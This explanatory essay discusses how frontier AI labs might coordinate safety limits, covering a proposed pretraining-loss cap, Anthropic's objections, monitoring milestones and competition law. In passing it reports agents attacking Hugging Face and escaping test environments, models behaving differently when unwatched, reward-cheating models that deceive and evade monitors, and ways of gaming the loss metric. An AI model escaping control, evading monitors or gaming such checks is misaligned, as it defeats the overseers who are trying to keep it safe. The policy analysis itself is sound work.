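Looking back on this research in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, Andrew King writes that effective programmes tend to have an outside threat to discipline members, clear and impartial checks, and a forum for changing the rules. Certification in the chemical industry was disappointing, which suggests that the checks should also cover results as well as procedures. INPO had all of these features, along with some advantages that AI developers lack.

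| | Chemical makers, 1990s | Nuclear operators, about 2010 | Frontier AI developers, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | About 1,500, of which 130 to 160 took part | 26, all taking part | Six in the White House accord, several others outside it |
| Effect of one firm's accident on the rest | A worse reputation | A threat to the whole industry | Some shared pressure, but rivals may gain customers |
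| What outsiders can measure | Releases, if reported accurately | Shutdowns and radiation doses, with grades kept secret | Some safeguards, but hardly the risk of catastrophe |
| Gain from moving faster than rivals | Usually modest | Small | Potentially very large |

The small number of companies is the most encouraging part of the comparison. Six chief executives can meet even more easily than 26, and each would notice if another failed to keep up. But INPO's membership was complete, while several major developers remain outside the accord. New companies may not want to join either. Camacho (2026), in *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman*, reported in April that several nuclear start-ups were balking at joining INPO. In July TerraPower became the first company developing advanced reactors to join (*TerraPower becomes first advanced reactor company to join INPO*, Nuclear News,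 2026). A new body for AI would probably have more trouble recruiting start-ups than INPO, which has more than 40 years of standing and a powerful regulator behind it.

One AI developer's failures hurt the others only up to a point. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the incident and similar ones at other companies helped to bring about an accord that applied to all six. Yet California sued only OpenAI, and customers who lost confidence in OpenAI could quickly switch to Claude or Gemini. Most nuclear operators of the 1980s sold electricity in protected local markets, so they couldn't take one another's customers after an accident. A much worse AI disaster might hurt every developer by making the public distrust the entire industry, as Three Mile Island did.

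The nuclear industry's way of measuring safety would only partly work for AI. Nobody can count averted catastrophes, so nuclear inspectors use warning signs such as unplanned shutdowns. AI developers could report comparable figures, such as the number of times agents escaped from a test environment per thousand hours of testing. OpenAI's admission that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times would be easier to interpret alongside comparable figures from Anthropic and Google. The companies would first have to agree on what counts as an escape, and inspectors would have to check that no company lowered its rate by looking less hard. The rate would also be little help in detecting dangers that no earlier model had shown. The reactors that INPO inspected changed slowly, whereas a two-year inspection cycle would miss many generations of AI models.

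The comparison is weakest on speed. Nuclear companies weren't racing each other, and safety often paid for itself, since a plant that avoids emergency shutdowns sells more electricity. AI developers also profit from some kinds of safety, because businesses don't want agents that delete their files. But a long delay for testing can still give a rival an advantage. King and Lenox note that limited competition was one of the conditions that helped INPO, and it is the one AI companies are least able to reproduce.

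The same rivalry makes inspection by peers awkward. An engineer from another utility could learn little that would hurt the plant's owner, but a Google researcher inspecting Anthropic could learn a great deal. An AI version of INPO would therefore need mostly permanent staff. In 2010 INPO had about 400 people and a budget of $99 million, while METR has about 35 employees. The AI companies could easily afford to fund an organization of INPO's size. They would also need advice on competition law, which King and Lenox say often limits how far an industry can punish its own members.

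One of INPO's practices would be easier to copy. It sends lessons from incidents to all its members after removing the plant's name, so operators can learn from a mistake without exposing the company that made it. AI developers could do the same for escapes and failed safeguards, while a government office receives the version with names. They would have to leave out details that might help attackers or reveal how a model was trained, but a description of how a test environment failed seldom needs those details.

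## Could rival labs agree on a common limit to AI capability?

Frontier developers have no agreed measure of how capable their models are, whereas nuclear operators could compare their plants because they had agreed on how to count shutdowns and radiation doses. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure of capability and a limit that no lab would pass until people had better ways of monitoring AI. Anthropic replied with its own data and several objections. By early December the labs were discussing a common limit, but none had signed one.

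### How the proposal arose

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for compulsory testing of advanced models for dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he thought more aggressive rules might be needed later. In July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies signed a call for slower development.

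Amodei adopted that position himself in mid-September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His first reason was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that OpenAI's agents had gone after targets nobody had asked them to attack in the Hugging Face attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

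Amodei had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. Now, he argued, even an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. He did not ask companies to stop training. He wanted them to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. His plan had three steps:

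1. Every frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, both responded favourably. Later that month Altman told the UN Security Council that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent escaped from a training environment. The company said it did so "at a real competitive cost", as quoted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

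On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to measure a common limit on AI capability. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he also published OpenAI's own measurements. He acknowledged that this gave competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but considered shared safety measures more urgent.

Both chief executives published essays on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and as people become more capable. Before passing each limit, a lab would have to show that it had adequate safeguards. Altman and Brockman promise never to build superintelligence if doing so means giving up human control, and write, "This is a commitment every frontier lab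 should be willing to make."

On the same day, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a possible law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators. The law would also set "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better AI without human involvement, and provide for pacing frontier AI development more generally.

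Four days later, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own measurements and said he was eager to work on shared ones, but he did not think OpenAI's measure could support a limit by itself.

### What pretraining loss measures

A language model first learns by predicting text, in a stage called pretraining that produces a base model. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Pretraining loss measures how badly the base model predicts tokens in text it has not seen before, so a lower loss is better.

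Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, the tester looks up the probability that the model gave to the one that actually came next, and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The average is the loss. Here is the calculation for two invented models:

| Next token | Model A's probability | Model A's loss | Model B's probability | Model B's loss |
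|---|---|---|---|---|
| really | 20% | 1.61 | 25% | 1.39 |
| like | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
| chocolate | 10% | 2.30 | 20% | 1.61 |
| **Average** | | **1.54** | | **1.17** |

Model B has the lower loss because it assigned the sentence a higher probability. Perplexity expresses the same result on another scale. Model A's loss of 1.54 corresponds to a perplexity of about 4.6, which is the uncertainty of a choice among 4.6 equally likely tokens. Model B's perplexity is 3.2. Researchers also call the loss "log-perplexity".

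OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a loss of about 0.904, so it typically gave the right token a probability of about 40%. At a loss of 0.69 the typical probability would be 50%. Even small differences in loss have accompanied large differences in what models can do.

The loss is also falling faster. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for METR. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, seven times as fast.

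The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the measurement method produced the shape of the curve, and OpenAI admits that its sample of text was small. OpenAI also changed the way it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it isn't clear that the chart corrects for this. thezvi reports these doubts in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) but thinks the curve is unlikely to be an artefact.

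Pachocki argues for using loss as the measure on the grounds that new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, whether people or machines did the research behind it. Loss also has the advantage of falling gradually during a training run, so a lab can see a limit coming and stop. By contrast, labs usually can't test whether a model can help build a weapon until they have a model good enough to take the test.

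But a loss figure doesn't show which abilities a model will have. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he doesn't know what they will be. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. The capability thresholds in safety frameworks, though vague, at least name the danger, whereas a loss limit would be set without knowing what level is safe.

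### How a limit would work

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central paragraph of Pachocki's proposal. It leaves the details open, but an agreement along those lines would probably work like this:

1. The labs agree on how to measure loss, and on any other measurements that will count.
2. They set a first limit, for example a loss of 0.70.
3. They name a milestone in people's ability to understand and monitor AI.
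4. Each lab promises not to train a model below a loss of 0.70 until somebody has reached the milestone.
5. Once that has happened, they set a lower limit and a harder milestone.

Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. Chain-of-thought monitors check the reasoning a model writes while it works for signs of bad intentions. They are among the best tools labs have, but he expects them to become less reliable as models improve. He also expects models to get better at noticing when they are being tested.

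The milestone for lifting the limit matters as much as the limit itself. If the labs promised only to wait for "adequate monitoring", each would decide for itself when to stop waiting. They could instead agree that a new monitor must catch 99% of cases in which a model sabotages its work. Outside testers could plant 500 such cases and count how many the monitor caught. But a model that recognised the test might behave differently when it thought nobody was watching, so a good result would not prove that the monitor could catch 99% of real sabotage.

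Zach Stein-Perlman, who reviewed the White House promises in 2024, commented under Davidmanheim's post that nobody knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or is likely to find out soon. If he is right, the labs will eventually have to either stay at the first limit for years or declare the milestone reached on weak evidence, and commercial pressure would favour declaring it reached.

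### What a loss limit would miss

Kaplan's first objection is that loss does not measure what a model learns after pretraining. Labs then use reinforcement learning to teach models to write software, solve scientific problems and behave as helpful assistants. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward.

oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists the figures. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR also used in its assessment of the company.

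| Model | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have nearly the same loss, but their scores are 15.5 points apart. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped OpenAI from training GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Anthropic's models show the same pattern on its own measurements. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost equal losses, while their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

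This is a decisive objection to a limit based on loss alone, although GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 show why people take loss seriously. OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length, but not GPT-4o or GPT-4.5, and of those last two, the model with the lower loss scored ten points higher. Loss seems to be a good guide to how capable a base model is, but not to how much a lab has since improved it.

The second objection is that a lab could manipulate its model's loss. Developers usually want their models to do well on a test, but under a limit they would want them to look worse than they are. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives an extreme example: a model that can never produce the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

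A lab could alter a model so that it always reserved 10% of its probability for a meaningless token. Every real token would then get nine tenths of its previous probability, and the loss would rise by about 0.105, for example from 0.69 to almost 0.80. At the 2026 rate, that difference equals about eight months of progress. The model would still rank the real tokens in the same order, and the lab could remove the alteration whenever it liked.

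An inspector with access to the model would spot this trick quickly. Kaplan also worries about changes in how labs organise training or format the test, which could have innocent explanations. For instance, a lab might move much of its code from pretraining to a later stage that doesn't count. Davidmanheim concedes that a lab could deliberately spoil its result on a known set of text, but thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives. That may well be true, since developers can also make a model do badly on a capability test.

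Kaplan's third objection is that labs that reached the limit would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which may be the more dangerous way to improve a model. A model that learns from rewards can learn to get them by cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, connects this to research Anthropic published in November 2025. In that research, models that had learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations quite unlike their training.

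Labs could also keep doing research during the wait. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) notes Anthropic's concern that they would find better training methods in that time. When the limit was lifted, they might apply two years of discoveries at once, causing a sudden jump in capability instead of a gradual rise. Stein-Perlman makes the same point and would rather cap the computing power labs use, because researchers need it to test their ideas. His second choice is a compulsory delay before labs deploy new models.

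Pachocki proposed limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", so Kaplan's objections do not refute his proposal. They show that the limits would have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

### Why the published figures are not comparable

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a curve, but readers can't compare the losses directly because each lab measured its models on its own private code. If Anthropic's code is more repetitive than OpenAI's, it will be easier to predict, and Anthropic's models will have a lower loss without being any better. According to oaoage, Kaplan says that readers can compare only the slopes of the curves.

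The labs also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 91. One lab splits the passage into 100 tokens, so its average loss is 0.91. The other splits it into 130, so its average is 0.70. Under a limit of 0.70 per token, the second lab would have to stop while the first could continue.

Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple limit on loss per token would bind Anthropic sooner. Several OpenAI employees answered that the company was not making a specific proposal and that adjusting for the difference wouldn't be hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, since testers can divide the total loss by the number of characters instead. But Davidmanheim objects that competitors should not have to argue for a fair rule after one company has chosen the measure.

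The bigger obstacle is that the labs use different code. They need a common set of text, but if they know what it contains, they can prepare for it. An evaluator could collect new text every few months, keep it secret and run each lab's base models on it. Ivanov did something similar with open-weight models, which anyone can download, using only text that had appeared after the models' training data ended.

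### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov tried to estimate how fast models would keep improving if their base models did not. He took 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and proceeded as follows:

1. He measured the loss of each base model on code, web pages and other text, and adjusted for the different ways of splitting text into tokens.
2. He looked up each finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index.
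3. He fitted an equation that predicts the score from the base model's loss and the finished model's release date. It explained 90% of the variation in scores.
4. In that equation, a later release date adds 6.9 points a year when the loss stays the same.
5. He compared this with the best open-weight models of the period, whose scores rose by 13.3 points a year.

Dividing 6.9 by 13.3 gives 52%, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same ratio held for the leading labs under a limit, they would need about 23 months to make the progress they now make in a year, or between 16 and 34 months across the confidence interval.

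The estimate is useful but based on a small sample. Ivanov had to leave out one large model because it did not fit on his machine, and analysing a single lab's models could change the result considerably. He doubts that the figure applies to closed models, particularly if a limit made later training the only way to make progress.

He concludes that a loss limit could "at most halve" the speed of progress, but the data don't quite establish that. If labs moved their best researchers and most of their chips to reinforcement learning, they might slow down much less. But they might also run out of things to teach the same base model, which would slow them down more. That didn't happen in his sample because developers kept producing better base models.

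Ivanov recognises that halving the speed of progress would still be a big effect for a single rule. The slowdown would help most if labs used the extra time to improve monitoring.

### What else the labs could measure

According to oaoage, Kaplan wants to combine measures of a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also plans to share such data with OpenAI and others.

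A limit on benchmark scores would have caught o1 and o3. But benchmarks become less useful as models approach full marks, while Lorica notes that loss has remained a good measure of progress. A limit on the ability to evade monitors most directly addresses the danger that the agreement is meant to prevent. If people could reliably see what a very capable model was doing, its lab might have little reason to stop. This limit is also the hardest to test, because a model that is good at evading monitors may also be good at hiding that ability.

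The third limit would address recursive self-improvement, which Kaplan says labs must not allow without human oversight. Evaluators have some experience measuring this, but METR could not publish most of its best evidence from Anthropic. A common limit on how much AI speeds up AI research would require labs to let rivals check the figures they are least willing to show them.

Anthropic had suggested a partly different set of measurements in September. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of what share of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. These figures describe the company more than its models, so they could reveal a lab that stayed under a loss limit while automating most of its research.

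The simplest way to combine the measures would be to make a lab stop when any one of them reached its limit. The lab would then have to manipulate all of them to avoid stopping. But it would also stop unnecessarily more often, and the labs would have more numbers to argue about.

### Setting, checking and enforcing the limit

Altman and Brockman say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin points out that they don't say where to set that threshold, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't.

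The only published figure is Pachocki's range of 0.68 to 0.70. OpenAI would have needed about eleven months to cross that range at the old rate of progress, but would need less than seven weeks at the 2026 rate. Negotiators could therefore spend longer arguing about which end of the range to choose than OpenAI would take to cross it. Labs would also have to agree on a limit before models become dangerous. If one lab passed the limit during the talks, the others would have to ask it to stop using a model it had already paid for.

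Checking compliance would require access to unreleased models. OpenAI's chart includes one such model, and a limit that ignored them would miss the models most likely to speed up AI research. Amodei's embedded evaluators could run the common test on every base model they knew about. To look for hidden training runs, they could compare the number of chips a lab has with the work those chips are known to have done. They would need figures on computing power for this, a subject that Anthropic excluded from METR's assessment.

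For now Anthropic is the only lab known to have given evaluators this sort of access, and under a common limit each lab would want its rivals to grant the same access. The evaluators could report only whether a model was above or below the limit, so that competitors wouldn't learn how close their models were in capability.

At present, a lab that broke the agreement would lose only its reputation. The labs could write the limit into the safety frameworks that California already requires them to follow, but according to the earlier payoff analysis, the state's fines are far too small to deter a lab that expects to gain a lead. The other labs could threaten to resume training as soon as an evaluator reported a breach. That threat would be a stronger deterrent, but carrying it out would end the agreement.

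In the meantime, each lab is choosing its own restrictions. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. It also reports that Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. Outsiders can see when a model is released, but they need an evaluator to confirm whether the company waited the 14 days.

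### Developers who do not join

An agreement among the six companies in the White House accord would leave out every Chinese developer, as well as Mistral, Microsoft and Amazon. Amodei would start with democratic countries. He wants the United States to keep its controls on chip exports while seeking some cooperation with China, and he welcomes the White House's steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The export controls matter to his plan because the labs have room to slow down only while they are ahead.

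Ivanov's figures give a rough estimate of how long such a lead might last. The best models of all kinds have been improving by 16.6 points a year on Epoch's index. If a limit cut the leading labs' progress to 52% of that rate, they would gain about 8.6 points a year. Open-weight developers who ignored the limit and kept up their recent rate of 13.3 points a year would close the gap by 4.7 points a year. A hypothetical lead of ten points would last a little over two years.

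The outsiders might be slower in practice, because they learn a lot from the leaders' models and would have less to learn from. But they might be faster if they stole the leaders' work. Stein-Perlman is particularly worried about theft, because labs that stopped training larger models would still be accumulating better methods. If China stole all of those methods, he expects the leaders' restraint would suddenly end.

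Open-weight models are a problem for a loss limit. A developer could join the agreement, train a base model that stayed just within the limit and publish its weights. Anyone, including people outside the agreement, could then apply reinforcement learning to the model. The developer would still have complied with the agreement, and nobody could recall the weights.

Published models are also the easiest to check. Anyone with enough hardware can measure the loss of a published base model without the developer's permission, as Ivanov did. The members of an agreement could therefore decide in advance that the limit would end if an independent evaluator found that a published model had passed it. That would be a better escape clause than most in current safety frameworks, because no member could invoke it on its own judgement. It would not work if a Chinese lab kept its best model secret.

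### What competition law allows

Competition law exists to prevent competitors from making agreements such as one to delay better products. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and will need government support.

In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts are particularly hostile to rivals who agree to limit what they produce, and customers who win a case can collect three times their losses. Good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members on the grounds that cheap engineering endangered the public. The court said that anyone who thought competition too dangerous for an industry should take that argument to Congress.

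Each lab can legally publish its own loss, adopt its own limit, and join the others in lobbying for legislation. Agreeing on how to measure something usually carries much less legal risk than agreeing on how much of it to sell. Kaplan describes Pachocki's proposal as one that labs could use "individually", which is legally safer than describing it as a mutual promise.

Even a public proposal carries some risk. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper advertising inserts, because it had used a call with investors to suggest ending a price war with its only competitor. A safety limit has a far better justification than higher prices, so the labs have less reason to worry. But if several of them stopped training at the same loss in the same month after their leaders had exchanged essays about it, a court might well infer that they had agreed to.

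Congress could exempt agreements to limit AI capability from competition law, or set the limit itself. The government may already be able to protect such agreements under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets it sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives those who follow them a defence against competition claims. It did this in 2020 so that makers of medical supplies could coordinate during the pandemic. Officials would have to decide whether slowing AI down counts as preparing for national defence, and this would be an unusual use of a law intended mainly to increase production.

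### Data, legislation or no limit at all

Many people who doubt that loss is the right measure still welcomed the figures. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity natural to track and hoped that other companies would publish theirs. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. On 30 November, Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to follow, and complained that Anthropic had not named a concrete alternative. Anthropic published its curve on 4 December.

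This exchange deserves some credit because OpenAI gave its competitors information they wanted, whereas a company gives up little by signing a statement in favour of safety. If more labs did the same, people could at least see whether the whole industry was accelerating. But sharing such figures about capability can also make a close race worse, so it would be better for the labs to exchange them as part of an agreement than as a substitute for one.

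Others think the companies shouldn't be the ones deciding. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives are driving a race to the bottom, but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that when Amodei called for everyone to slow down, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei partly answers this objection in his second essay, where he calls for legislation. A law could bind companies that would never volunteer and set penalties large enough to influence them. It would also settle the question of competition law, at least in the country that passed it.

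Different limits favour different companies, so it matters who writes the rule. A fixed limit on capability holds back the leader most, but if every company has to slow down by the same proportion, the leader stays ahead for longer. OpenAI has proposed a fixed limit, while Anthropic's Amodei has put more emphasis on the rate of progress. Both may be sincere, but if Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead, each approach also suits the company that favours it.

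Some critics consider the proposals far too weak. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's essay a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That fairly describes what OpenAI has committed to so far, since a limit that can loosen and has no starting point does not restrict anybody. Davidmanheim would first stop all training until the labs have agreed on rules. This would remove the incentive to keep training while negotiations drag on, but the labs would have to agree to stop, which is much harder than agreeing on rules.

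Opponents of any limit have serious arguments too. When Amodei called for compulsory testing in June, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using strict rules to lock in its dominance, or of using frightening scenarios as marketing. Altman and Brockman themselves write that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power. If a few companies met regularly to decide how good their products could be, they would weaken all three benefits.

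If AI speeds up medicine, delaying it also means more people die. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He opposes a complete pause partly for this reason and partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Medical researchers could still use existing models under a limit on new ones. But people who expect the next generation of models to find the cures can reasonably ask what labs would learn during the delay that they could not learn without it.
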